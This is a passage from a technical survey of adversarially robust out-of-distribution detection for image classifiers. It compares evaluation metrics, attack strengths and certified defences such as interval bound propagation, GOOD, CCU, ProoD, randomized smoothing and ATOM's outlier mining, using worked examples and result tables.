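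Papers also disagree about how a detector should treat an attacked in-distribution image. Azizmalayeri and colleagues want the detector to accept a slightly perturbed image of a frog because it still shows a frog, whereas Lorenz and colleagues want the detector to flag it because the perturbation has made the classifier label it as something else. A detector whose score ignores small perturbations would be ideal in the first test but would have an AUC of about 0.5 in the second. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects to earlier work that counts attacked in-distribution images as OOD. Both goals are reasonable, but an AUC from one test cannot support a claim about the other. The 2019 test in which ACET separated attacked house numbers from unaltered ones was of the second kind.

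### Fooling the classifier or the detector

Much recent work concerns post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a trained classifier without retraining it. The simplest score is confidence. Others use the raw class scores or the distance between internal features. With these detectors, it is easy to confuse an attack on the classifier, which aims for a wrong label, with an attack on the detector, which aims for a wrong decision to accept or reject.

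Lorenz and colleagues separated the two definitions and tested the first. They attacked only the classifier, then checked whether 16 post-hoc detectors could detect the attacks. None did so reliably. Only the two based on Mahalanobis distances between internal features showed some ability, against some attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The test was rather easy for the detectors, since the attacker did not try to evade them.

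A defence that withstands an attack on its classifier may still fail when its detector is attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked in-distribution images to test OSAD, a defence whose original evaluation had attacked only the classifier. Its detection AUC was 0.813 under an attack on the classifier but 0.544 under an attack on the detector. The classifier's accuracy was lower under the attack on the classifier (42%) than under the attack on the detector (78%).

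An attacker may want the classifier to mislabel an image and the detector to accept it. *TriScore* (2026) measures how often both happen when the detector's threshold rejects 5% of ordinary in-distribution images. The attack's objective is the sum of a term for fooling the classifier and a weighted term for evading the detector. When the weight is zero, the attack targets only the classifier.

| Classifier | Success, classifier attack only | Success, best weight tested | Success, weight of 4 |
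|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 21.6% |

Swin-T looks the safest of the four models when the attacker ignores the detector, but it is the least safe when the attacker takes the detector into account. The attack also fails if it puts too much weight on evading the detector, presumably because it no longer changes the label. Testing with only one badly chosen weight would have made all four models look fairly robust.

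Threat models differ in the attacker's knowledge as well as the attacker's aim. Stoica and colleagues defend a detector by adding random noise to 25 copies of each input and combining the median of their scores with a measure of how much the scores vary. At 8/255, this raises the AUC on attacked OOD inputs from 0.038 to 0.527 when confidence is the underlying score. But in this comparison the attack follows only the gradient of the underlying score, so it targets the whole of the undefended detector but only part of the defended one. Attacks prepared on other networks are weaker still. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues transferred attacks on both kinds of input to ATD, its AUC stayed between 0.865 and 0.928, compared with 0.693 when the attacker had full access.

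### How to count a success

Papers that use otherwise identical tests may still count successful attacks differently. Meinke and Hein's success rate uses the median in-distribution confidence as its threshold, while the FPR at 95% TPR uses a much lower one. If the lower threshold is 0.60 and the median is 0.99, an attacked image with a confidence of 0.80 counts as a failed attack under the first measure and as an accepted OOD input under the second. The success rate therefore can't exceed the FPR on the same images, so the 64.5% success rate against ACET2 on CIFAR-10 is a lower bound on its FPR in that test.

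The AUC and the FPR constrain each other only loosely. If p is the FPR at 95% TPR, a fraction 1 − p of the OOD inputs is rejected. These inputs all have lower confidence than the 95% of in-distribution images above the threshold, so the AUC is at least 0.95(1 − p). The accepted OOD inputs all have higher confidence than the remaining 5% of in-distribution images, so the AUC is at most 1 − 0.05p. For example, ACET's FPR of 74.45% under the l∞ attack is compatible with any AUC from 0.24 to 0.96, and its actual AUC was 0.781.

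Under the joint attack, FPR and AUC give different pictures of OE and ACET trained on Tiny Images. At the threshold used to compute FPR, both models accept nearly all attacked images, with FPRs of 99.99% for OE and 96.88% for ACET. Their AUCs are much further apart, at 0.002 and 0.537. ACET still gives many attacked images less confidence than it gives typical CIFAR-10 photographs, so a stricter threshold would reject some of them, but it would also reject more in-distribution images.

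### What a paper needs to report

The name of a method is not enough to identify what its authors tested. "ACET" has meant training on blurred noise with a radius of 0.3, on Tiny Images with a radius of 0.01, and, in Chen and colleagues' experiments, on Tiny Images with a radius of 8/255, five PGD steps and half of the outliers left unattacked. For others to compare its figures, a paper needs to give at least the following:

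- **Training:** the outliers, the loss, and the region and number of steps of any attack used in training.
- **Test inputs:** which side the attack alters, the source and number of the seeds, and the correct decision for an attacked in-distribution image.
- **Permitted changes:** the norm, the radius and the scale of the pixel values, and whether the result must be a valid image. A Mahalanobis ball also requires the covariance matrix, any floor on its eigenvalues, and the radius for each seed.
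- **Attack:** the exact quantity it maximises, the parts of the detector it takes gradients through, the step size, and the number of steps and restarts for every method.
- **Measures:** the AUC and the FPR for each OOD collection before and after the attack, with the threshold and the choice of positive class, plus accuracy and the spread over several training runs.

To make tests stronger, Lorenz and colleagues also advise against relying on single-step gradient attacks or on small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They recommend testing each defence against attacks designed specifically for it, including ones that approximate the gradient where the defence has none.

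Authors could settle many of the remaining differences by publishing the classifier's confidence on every test image before and after the attack. Anyone could then compute the AUC, the FPR at any threshold or the success rate against the median without retraining the network or repeating the attack.

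## Can low confidence under attack be reliably tested or guaranteed?

An adversarial AUC is an upper limit on the worst-case AUC, because a better attack could lower it. A guaranteed AUC is a lower limit, calculated from a proved bound on the network's confidence on every permitted image, so no attack within the threat model can push the AUC below it. For most of the networks so far, the guaranteed AUC is 0, so the only evidence of their robustness is the adversarial AUC, and its reliability depends on the quality of the attack.

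### Why attacks fail around outliers

PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change an image. A ReLU unit with a negative input returns zero and has a gradient of zero, so if every unit in some layer has a negative input, small changes to the image have no effect on the output. PGD then has no direction to move in and stays where it started, even if an image with high confidence lies a little further away.

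Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes is 20 · ReLU(x − 0.6), where x is a single pixel value. The seed has x = 0.5, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.3. Below 0.6 the confidence is 0.5 and the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack that starts at the seed stays there, while one that starts at 0.65 reaches 0.8, where the confidence is 0.98.

Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this is a bigger problem around outliers than around in-distribution images. An accurate classifier is unlikely to be completely flat around a picture it has to label, but flatness around outliers is exactly what methods such as ACET train for. Even their 500-step Auto-PGD attack often got stuck on MNIST. With a radius of 0.3, a random starting point was usually so far from the seed that it landed in a flat region. They made three changes:

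- **Nearby starts:** on MNIST, the random starting points stay within 0.01 of the seed.
- **High-contrast starts:** a further attack on MNIST begins at the image with the most contrast the ball allows. Values above 0.7 become 1, and all others fall by 0.3 or to zero. Such images were more likely to have a usable gradient.
- **Transferred starts:** the best images found against every other network serve as starting points, since an image that fools one network often fools another.

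Without the transferred images, CEDA looked much more robust than it was. OE did not show this effect, which surprised the researchers because the two losses have nearly the same aim. Since CEDA's weaknesses were harder to find directly, the attacks may still have missed some, which casts some doubt on its lead over OE under attack, such as 0.257 against 0.037 on house numbers.

Later tests found more cases of overrated robustness. Meinke and colleagues attacked the networks that Chen and colleagues had published with *ATOM*. They ran PGD from seven starting points for each image, including a reduced-contrast copy, and added Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. Chen and colleagues' strongest attack, at a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), had left ACET for CIFAR-100 with an FPR of 87%. At a radius of 0.01, the new attacks lowered that network's AUC to 0.002 with CIFAR-10 as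 the outliers and 0.000 with house numbers, which implies an FPR above 99%.

The published ACET network for CIFAR-10 was much more robust, with an adversarial AUC of 0.805 on CIFAR-100 and 0.876 on house numbers. The retrained version, which used OpenImages instead of Tiny Images as outliers, had scored only 0.040 and 0.046. This difference weakens the argument that retraining did not cause ACET's poor results in 2022.

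More attacks do not always make a stronger test. Both groups attacked GOOD80, a network that Bitterwolf and colleagues had trained with a method described below. Its adversarial AUC on house numbers was 0.414 in the 2020 test and 0.674 in the 2022 test, although the later test used more starting points and a gradient-free search. The 2022 description mentions no transferred attacks, which may explain the difference. The guaranteed AUC hardly changed (0.380 and 0.375) because it does not depend on the strength of the attack.

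### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an interval for each number inside a network that must contain that number for every image in the ball. It starts with the pixels, whose intervals run from x − ε to x + ε, and works through the network layer by layer.

Take one unit that computes ReLU(2a − b + 0.1), where a and b are pixel values of 0.5 and the radius is 0.1. At the seed, its output is 0.6. Within the ball, both pixels can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Because a has a positive weight and b a negative one, the output is highest when a is at its maximum and b at its minimum, and lowest in the opposite case:

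- highest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9
- lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3

The next layer receives the interval from 0.3 to 0.9. For a whole layer with weights W and offsets c, the rule is

upper = ReLU(W⁺ · previous upper + W⁻ · previous lower + c)

lower = ReLU(W⁺ · previous lower + W⁻ · previous upper + c)

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. This costs little more than running the network normally.

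The intervals are always valid but often too wide, because IBP ignores connections between units. Suppose the next layer subtracts a from the unit above. IBP gives a maximum of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which uses a = 0.6 for the unit but a = 0.4 for the subtraction. Since a must have the same value in both places, the true maximum of (2a − b + 0.1) − a is 0.3. These errors build up over many layers, and the final bound on confidence in an ordinary network is usually 100%. OE and ACET therefore have a guaranteed AUC of 0. IBP can't establish a higher guarantee for them, but an attack may not be able to lower their AUC that far.

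Training can fix much of this. The bounds are differentiable, so a network can learn weights for which the intervals stay narrow.

### From intervals to a bound on confidence

Confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(f_k(x)) gives

p_k(x) = 1 / (exp(f₁(x) − f_k(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x) − f_k(x)))

Let D_kl be the IBP upper bound on f_k − f_l anywhere in the ball, with D_kk = 0. Replacing each difference with its bound can only make the denominator smaller, so for every image in the ball

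confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / (exp(−D_k1) + … + exp(−D_kK))

With ten classes, if D_kl is 1 for every pair of different classes, the confidence cannot exceed 0.23 anywhere in the ball. If D_kl is 5 for every pair, the bound is 0.94. Bitterwolf and colleagues subtract the last-layer weights of the two classes before computing the interval, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

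They use this bound to evaluate networks but found it numerically unusable as a training loss. For training they take only the largest difference, D. Each of the K terms in the denominator is at least exp(−D), so the confidence is at most exp(D)/K. Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), minimises the following loss on each outlier:

L_out(z) = log(D²/2 + 1)

The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when D can be very large. If D is 1,000, the loss is about 13. When D is small, the loss is close to D²/2, so training keeps pushing all the scores together throughout the ball. GOOD also has to increase the radius and the weight of the outlier loss slowly, because if the full loss applies from the start, the network may collapse to uniform predictions on every input and never recover.

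### Dropping the hardest outliers

Enforcing a low upper bound on confidence for some outliers, such as an image of a dog, would harm the classifier. Quantile training therefore enforces worst-case low confidence only around the easier outliers. In each batch, it sorts the outliers by worst-case loss, keeps that loss for a fixed share with the lowest values, and sets the radius to zero for the rest. GOOD80 keeps it for 80%, which is 102 of the 128 outliers in a batch. The other 26 still train the network towards low confidence, but only at the image itself. GOOD100 keeps the worst-case loss for every outlier, while GOOD0 has no worst-case term and resembles OE or CEDA.

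The table shows the AUC on unaltered images, under attack, and guaranteed. All the networks used Tiny Images as outliers.

| Classifier and radius | OOD inputs | GOOD100 | GOOD80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 0.996 / 0.977 / 0.973 | 1.000 / 0.935 / 0.877 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | LSUN classrooms | 0.999 / 0.992 / 0.989 | 1.000 / 0.988 / 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 / 0.547 / 0.542 | 0.856 / 0.482 / 0.423 |
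| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | House numbers | 0.755 / 0.589 / 0.569 | 0.940 / 0.414 / 0.380 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | LSUN classrooms | 0.752 / 0.615 / 0.610 | 0.933 / 0.669 / 0.552 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Uniform noise | 0.995 / 0.992 / 0.990 | 0.958 / 0.954 / 0.953 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clothing | 1.000 / 0.965 / 0.780 | 0.998 / 0.903 / 0.555 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.990 / 0.538 / 0.033 | 0.979 / 0.631 / 0.034 |

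For house numbers, GOOD100 is close to ideal. No attack within a radius of 0.03 can push its AUC on CIFAR-100 below 0.973. The attacks tested lowered it to 0.977, so a better attack within that radius could lower it by at most another 0.004. Its accuracy is 96.3%, slightly higher than the 95.5% after normal training.

For CIFAR-10, the guarantee is far weaker even though the radius is three times smaller. GOOD100's guaranteed AUC of 0.542 on CIFAR-100 is barely above chance, and its AUC on unaltered images (0.700) is well below that of normal training (0.843). GOOD80 raises the AUC on unaltered images to 0.856, but its guaranteed AUC falls to 0.423. The guarantee can still be useful for a single image. GOOD80 provably keeps confidence on the earlier chimpanzee picture below 22.7% anywhere in the ball, whereas an attack on OE raised it to 100%.

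On handwritten letters, GOOD100's worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0.033, the proven lower bound, to 0.538, the lowest value the best attacks reached. But on unaltered letters, GOOD100 is much better than OE (0.990 against 0.927), although it wasn't trained on letters. Worst-case training can therefore improve ordinary detection when the outliers don't conflict with the classes.

### How the outliers limit the guarantee

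An IBP bound is a proof about one network and one seed. It holds regardless of where the seed comes from, so anyone can compute it for a new image. But whether the bound is low depends on what the network learned from its training outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the difference between house numbers and CIFAR-10 to overlapping classes. Close-ups of digits are rare in Tiny Images, but pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes remain even after filtering, and low confidence all around an outlier dog spreads to real CIFAR-10 dogs. GOOD's mean confidences fit this explanation:

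| Network | Own test images | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, mean upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, GOOD100 | 91.5% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 | 64.1% | 23.1% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD100 | 49.6% | 34.7% | 46.0% |

GOOD100 lowers the upper bound for CIFAR-10, but it also lowers confidence on the images the classifier should recognise, so the two values end up close together. Quantile training helps because it exempts many problematic outliers without anyone having to label them. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined a training batch for a CIFAR-10 network and found that some of the exempted images showed CIFAR-10 classes.

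Overlap is probably not the only cause. If 5% of the outliers were indistinguishable from CIFAR-10 images and there were no worst-case demand, the ideal confidence on those images would still be 0.957, as calculated earlier. GOOD100 gives them about half that. Photographs of animals and vehicles outside the ten classes may also be too similar to CIFAR-10 for a low bound, especially since IBP overestimates how far an attacker can raise the confidence. Retraining GOOD100 with OpenImages did not solve the problem, as its AUC on unaltered house numbers was only 0.626. But OpenImages also contains dogs and trucks, so a better test would use outliers with all ten classes removed by hand.

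GOOD reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a normally trained network of the same design. Ordinary networks reach 95%, but GOOD used a fairly shallow design because IBP bounds become loose in deep networks. When trained on CIFAR-100 with the same settings, GOOD reached less than 25% accuracy.

### The density-based guarantee

Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), the method of Meinke and Hein, avoids IBP altogether. It is the classifier they built around the mixture formula, with explicit estimates of the two densities. Each estimate is a sum of 100 bell-shaped Gaussian components in Mahalanobis distance, one set fitted to the in-distribution images and the other to Tiny Images. With equal priors, the output is

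p(y|x) = (p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + p(x|out)/K) / (p(x|in) + p(x|out))

The neural network supplies only p(y|x, in), which can never exceed 1. However badly an attack fools the network, the confidence therefore stays below a limit set by the density ratio:

confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b)/(1 + b)

Here b is an upper bound on p(x|in)/p(x|out) within the ball. Moving an image by at most R changes its distance to any component's centre by at most R, so CCU obtains b by assuming that the attacker can move the image R closer to every in-distribution centre and R further from every outlier centre.

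Suppose each density has a single component with equal weight, the in-distribution component has width 1 and the outlier component has width 2. (CCU keeps every outlier component at least twice as wide as any in-distribution one.) If the seed is 10 units from both centres, then

b = exp((10 + R)²/8 − (10 − R)²/2)

With ten classes, the bound on confidence is 10.0% at R = 2, 13% at R = 3 and 99.9% at R = 4. If the seed is only 3 units from both centres, the bound is 13% at the seed itself and 55% at R = 1. So the guarantee is strong for inputs far from the data but quickly becomes useless near it.

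The ellipsoids in Meinke and Hein's noise test were the largest in which CCU's confidence provably cannot exceed 1.1/K, or 11% for ten classes. No attack on CCU succeeded. Even if every attacked image reached the bound, the AUC would be 0.999 for house numbers, 0.947 for CIFAR-10 and 0.987 for CIFAR-100. It is lowest for CIFAR-10 because CCU's confidence is below 11% on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. These guarantees are not comparable with GOOD's, because Meinke and Hein sized each ellipsoid so that the bound would hold, whereas GOOD's guarantees cover a radius fixed in advance.

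CCU also guarantees that confidence approaches 1/K far from the training data, because the wider outlier components fade more slowly with distance and eventually dominate. This prevents the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts.

A hundred Gaussian components are too crude to tell real photographs apart, such as a CIFAR-10 truck and a CIFAR-100 pickup truck. When an attacker raises the network's own confidence near such images, the densities therefore do little to lower the final confidence. Within an l∞ radius of 0.01, attacks reduced the AUC of a CCU classifier for CIFAR-10 to 0.233 on CIFAR-100 and 0.148 on house numbers, only slightly better than OE's 0.110 and 0.037. CCU's proof covers noise-like inputs in its own Mahalanobis regions, and its bounds guaranteed nothing, even for noise, when converted to l∞ balls.

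### ProoD: a separate network for the proof

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later combined the two ideas in ProoD. It keeps the mixture formula but replaces the densities with a discriminator, a small network that estimates p(in|x), the probability that an image is in-distribution. Because the classifier's own confidence is at most 1, the combined confidence anywhere in the ball satisfies

confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · max p(in|x)

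Only the discriminator therefore needs IBP, and it has one score to bound instead of all the differences between K classes. The classifier can be a deep network of any design. Meinke and colleagues train the two parts in sequence:

1. Train the discriminator to score in-distribution images high and to keep the IBP upper bound low around outliers.
2. Add a constant Δ to the discriminator's score, then freeze it.
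3. Train the classifier with the OE loss on the combined output.

On unaltered outliers, the classifier already has low confidence. When an attack fools it, the discriminator limits the damage.

The constant is needed because the discriminator learns as if half of all inputs were worst-case outliers, so it gives many in-distribution images a low p(in|x) too. But raising its score also weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, the discriminator's odds that an image is in-distribution rise about twentyfold. A proved maximum of 0.20 for p(in|x) around a seed then becomes 0.83, and the bound on a ten-class network's confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

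The table compares ProoD with OE at a radius of 0.01. The CIFAR networks used OpenImages as outliers. The last classifier distinguishes nine kinds of animal in ImageNet photographs and used the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers.

| Classifier | OOD inputs | OE, before → after attack | ProoD, before → after attack | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 → 0.009 | 0.898 → 0.468 | 0.461 |
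| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.973 → 0.000 | 0.983 → 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 1.000 → 0.027 | 1.000 → 0.597 | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.774 → 0.002 | 0.766 → 0.174 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.923 → 0.000 | 0.915 → 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Nine animals | Flowers | 0.969 → 0.002 | 0.969 → 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Nine animals | Cars | 0.999 → 0.018 | 0.999 → 0.662 | 0.657 |

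ProoD gives a proven guarantee, and its accuracy is practically the same as with OE, at 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100. In all these rows, the guaranteed AUC is within 0.014 of the AUC measured under attack, so the worst case is known almost exactly.

ProoD's guarantees are modest, however. A guaranteed AUC of 0.461 means that an attacked CIFAR-100 image may still get higher confidence than a CIFAR-10 image more than half the time. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, attacks raised ProoD's false positive rate to between 98.7% and 100% on every CIFAR test set, so a tighter proof alone would not fix the problem. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method gives useful bounds on this measure. With the constant added, an image can have a proved confidence limit of 0.85, which ranks it below the most confident in-distribution images but does not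 get it rejected.

They also trained ProoD for CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images, using the same constant, so the two versions show what the choice of outliers does to a guarantee:

| OOD inputs | Unaltered, OpenImages | Unaltered, Tiny Images | Guaranteed, OpenImages | Guaranteed, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.960 | 0.461 | 0.419 |
| House numbers | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.533 | 0.488 |
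| LSUN classrooms | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.583 | 0.476 |
| Smooth noise | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.382 | 0.558 |

Training with Tiny Images gave better detection of unaltered CIFAR-100 images and a much stronger guarantee on smooth noise, but a weaker guarantee on all three sets of photographs. The best outliers for ordinary detection are therefore not necessarily the best for provable robustness. Five training runs with Tiny Images gave similar results, so the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

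A user can also attach the discriminator to an existing OE classifier without retraining it. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged and gives a guaranteed AUC of 0.447 on CIFAR-100, slightly below the full method's 0.461.

ProoD repairs overconfidence far from the data by forcing all weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The inputs to that layer come from ReLU units, so they cannot be negative. Along almost any ray from the origin, at least one of these inputs grows without limit and drives the discriminator's score towards minus infinity. Then p(in|x) tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1/K.

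### Smoothing: a proof for some methods, a test for others

Smoothing works with any architecture because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and combines the outputs. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used the average to derive a guarantee on OOD confidence. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged confidence can rise by at most about 0.8/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. Starting from a confidence p, an attacker who moves the image by r therefore reaches at most

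p + 0.8 · r/σ

This proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it holds only with high probability because p has to be estimated from random samples. The bound is also weak at the distances used here. Covering an l∞ ball of radius 0.01 on CIFAR images requires r = 0.55. Even if p is as low as 0.1, the bound stays below 100% only when σ is above about 0.49, which is a lot of noise for pixel values between 0 and 1.

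The theorem as Franco and colleagues state it also requires p to be above 0.5, a condition the formula above does not need. A good detector gives most OOD inputs a much lower p than that, and at the largest distance the theorem covers, its bound exceeds 100% once p passes about 0.66. Their full method, DISTRO, adds a diffusion model that removes noise before classification, and it gets its l∞ guarantee from a discriminator trained with IBP, as in ProoD.

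ROSS, the 2026 framework of Stoica and colleagues that scores 25 noisy copies of each input, offers only a test. If m is the median of those scores, s their median distance from m, and t the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + 0.05/s)

Inputs above the threshold get a bonus for stability, because scores are expected to vary less around in-distribution images than around OOD ones. For example, if t = 0.6 and m = 0.9, the score is 1.05 for a spread of 0.1 and 2.40 for a spread of 0.01.

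A smoothed median can in principle come with a certificate, but not a useful one at the settings ROSS uses. If an attacker moves an image by an l2 distance of r, the new median can be as high as the original scores' percentile that corresponds to r/σ standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. ROSS uses σ = 0.1, and an l∞ attack of 8/255 can move a CIFAR image by an l2 distance of 1.74, which is more than 17 standard deviations. Twenty-five noisy copies of the image are far too few to estimate a percentile that extreme.

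More noise makes the detector harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs. The table shows average AUCs for CIFAR-10 with an entropy-based score instead of confidence. The attack perturbs OOD inputs within a radius of 8/255 to raise their scores.

| Noise (σ) | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.505 |

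With the most noise, the attack makes little difference mainly because the detector was already close to chance.

Besides attacking the underlying score, Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS itself by averaging gradients over noisy copies. This second attack was weaker, leaving the AUC about three points higher. But they ran it with only five copies at one radius, so a more thorough version might be stronger.

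A related experiment suggests that attackers can defeat a stability score by targeting it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score that detects attacked in-distribution images by how unstable their predictions are. Against ordinary PGD at 4/255, its AUC was 0.80. When the attack also optimized for stability, the AUC fell to 0.09 because the attacked images had become more stable than the clean ones. This attack changed fewer labels, but an attacker of an OOD detector doesn't need a particular label, and in ROSS a stable image with high confidence would even receive the bonus.

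Other certificates cover related problems. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a detector rejects every adversarial example within a Euclidean radius, but the detector also rejects some clean images. The guarantee applies to altered in-distribution images, so it doesn't bound confidence on OOD inputs. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers models that answer questions about images. If no attack can change any answer's confidence by more than γ, then two answers whose confidences differ by more than 2γ must keep their order. None of the confidence measures it examines meets this condition with a γ small enough to be useful. Some still rank answers better than chance under attack, so a measure can have value without a worst-case proof.

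## Are hard or purpose-made outliers better than random ones?

Most of the methods so far take their outliers at random from a large collection. Many of those images soon stop being useful. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, quickly learns that pages of text are outliers and then learns very little from more of them. When Chen and colleagues trained a network on random Tiny Images for 100 epochs, it recognised most of them as outliers with near certainty by epoch 30. They therefore picked harder images from the same collection. Other researchers generate new images close to the in-distribution data.

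### Why nearby outliers can teach more

Suppose the in-distribution inputs are numbers between −10 and 10, and a detector accepts every number within r of zero. A training outlier at 100 only forces r below 100, while one at 12 forces it below 12. If the detector must still reject the outlier at 12 after an attacker moves it by up to 1, r has to be below 11.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed the same effect in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, with a small network and two classes of points on a plane. They drew 100 outliers from a square with sides of 100 and trained the network to be uncertain on them, but it stayed overconfident around the two classes. When they drew the 100 outliers from a square with sides of 40, the network was confident only on the two classes and uncertain in the rest of the larger square, including parts where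 it had seen no outliers.

Using more outliers from the large square should eventually have worked too. The small square's sides are 0.4 times as long, so it covers 16% of the area, and 625 outliers spread over the large square would be as dense near the classes as 100 in the small one. For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 dimensions, the corresponding share of the volume is 0.4 to the power 3,072, and no collection of outliers is large enough to compensate for such a small share.

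Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) calculate the cost of distance under attack in *RODEO*. In their model, in-distribution inputs, training outliers and OOD test inputs each form a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary a classifier can learn lies halfway between the in-distribution cloud and the training outliers. Say the OOD test inputs are centred 4 units from the in-distribution data, the training outliers lie in the same direction, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. The error rates are then:

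| Distance of the training outliers | In-distribution inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 69% |

If the training outliers are far from the in-distribution data, the detector's boundary can lie beyond most OOD inputs, so it accepts them. Even nearby outliers fail if they all lie on one side of the in-distribution data, because the detector then accepts everything on the other side. Mirzaei and colleagues show that spreading the outliers evenly in all directions prevents this, because the best boundary is then a sphere around the in-distribution data.

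### The theorem behind ATOM

Chen and colleagues prove a more detailed result for a similar model. Their in-distribution inputs come from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Nearly all such inputs lie at a distance of about σ√d from μ, so they form a thin shell. The detector accepts every input within a distance r of a centre u, and it has to learn both from data. The OOD inputs can follow any distribution that puts almost no probability within the following distance of μ:

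σ√d + σγ + ε√d

Here γ is a safety margin, and ε√d is the furthest that an l∞ attack of radius ε can move an input. A detector with u = μ and r = σ√d + σγ withstands all these attacks and rejects few in-distribution inputs.

The hard part is finding the centre, μ. The average of n training inputs typically misses μ by σ√(d/n), and the detector can tolerate an error of around σγ, so it needs about d/γ² in-distribution examples. Training with outliers on a slightly larger shell around μ reduces this to about d/γ⁴, because a badly placed centre lies too close to some of them. If d = 3,072 and γ is the eighth root of d, or about 2.7, the number needed falls from about 413 to 55, leaving out constant factors.

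Chen and colleagues model a real collection of outliers as a mixture in which only a small share lies on the useful shell, an equally small share is in-distribution data included by mistake, and the rest is far away. The distant outliers don't help distinguish a good centre from a bad one, since a detector with either centre rejects them. The stray in-distribution examples do harm, because training on them penalises a detector for accepting inputs it should accept. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate a rough centre from the in-distribution data and keep only outliers whose distance from it lies between a lower and an upper limit. They prove that a detector refined on this selection has low error rates even when the outliers come from this mixture.

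The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Unless the useful outliers cover their shell evenly, the number of outliers it requires grows like exp(Cγ⁴). In the example above, that is about 10²⁴ with C = 1, and the proof requires a sufficiently large C. If coverage is perfectly even and a tenth of the collection is useful, about 41,000 outliers would be enough, again ignoring constants. The attack must also be very small, with ε at most 0.0024σ in the same example. For pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25, that is about fifty times smaller than the 8/255 used in the experiments.

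The theorem also does not directly predict the experimental results. It is about needing fewer in-distribution examples, but all the CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same 50,000 examples. It mainly explains why a good selection rule might discard the nearest outliers as well as the distant ones.

### Mining 400,000 candidates per epoch

The name ATOM stands for adversarial training with informative outlier mining. The network has an extra class for outliers, and the detector rejects an input if the probability of that class, its outlier score, is high. ATOM therefore doesn't rely on low confidence in the ordinary classes. For CIFAR-10, each epoch works like this:

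1. Draw 400,000 Tiny Images at random and compute their outlier scores with the current network, without attacking them.
2. Sort them from the lowest score, which means most like in-distribution data, to the highest.
3. Skip the first 50,000, keep the next 100,000 and ignore the other 250,000.
4. Train on CIFAR-10 and the kept images, while five PGD steps within a radius of 8/255 lower the outlier scores of half the outliers in each batch.

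Chen and colleagues also trained one version with random outliers instead of mined ones and another with mined outliers but no attack. The table shows the FPR at 95% TPR on the four kinds of OOD input from their earlier comparison, with ACET for reference. All the networks used Tiny Images.

| Training | Natural | Corrupted | l∞-attacked | Jointly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 12.28% | 66.93% | 74.45% | 96.88% |
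| Extra class, attack, random outliers | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% |
| Extra class, mining, no attack | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

If training includes no attack, mining hard outliers gives no protection against the l∞ attack. Inputs near hard outliers remain as vulnerable as those near random ones.

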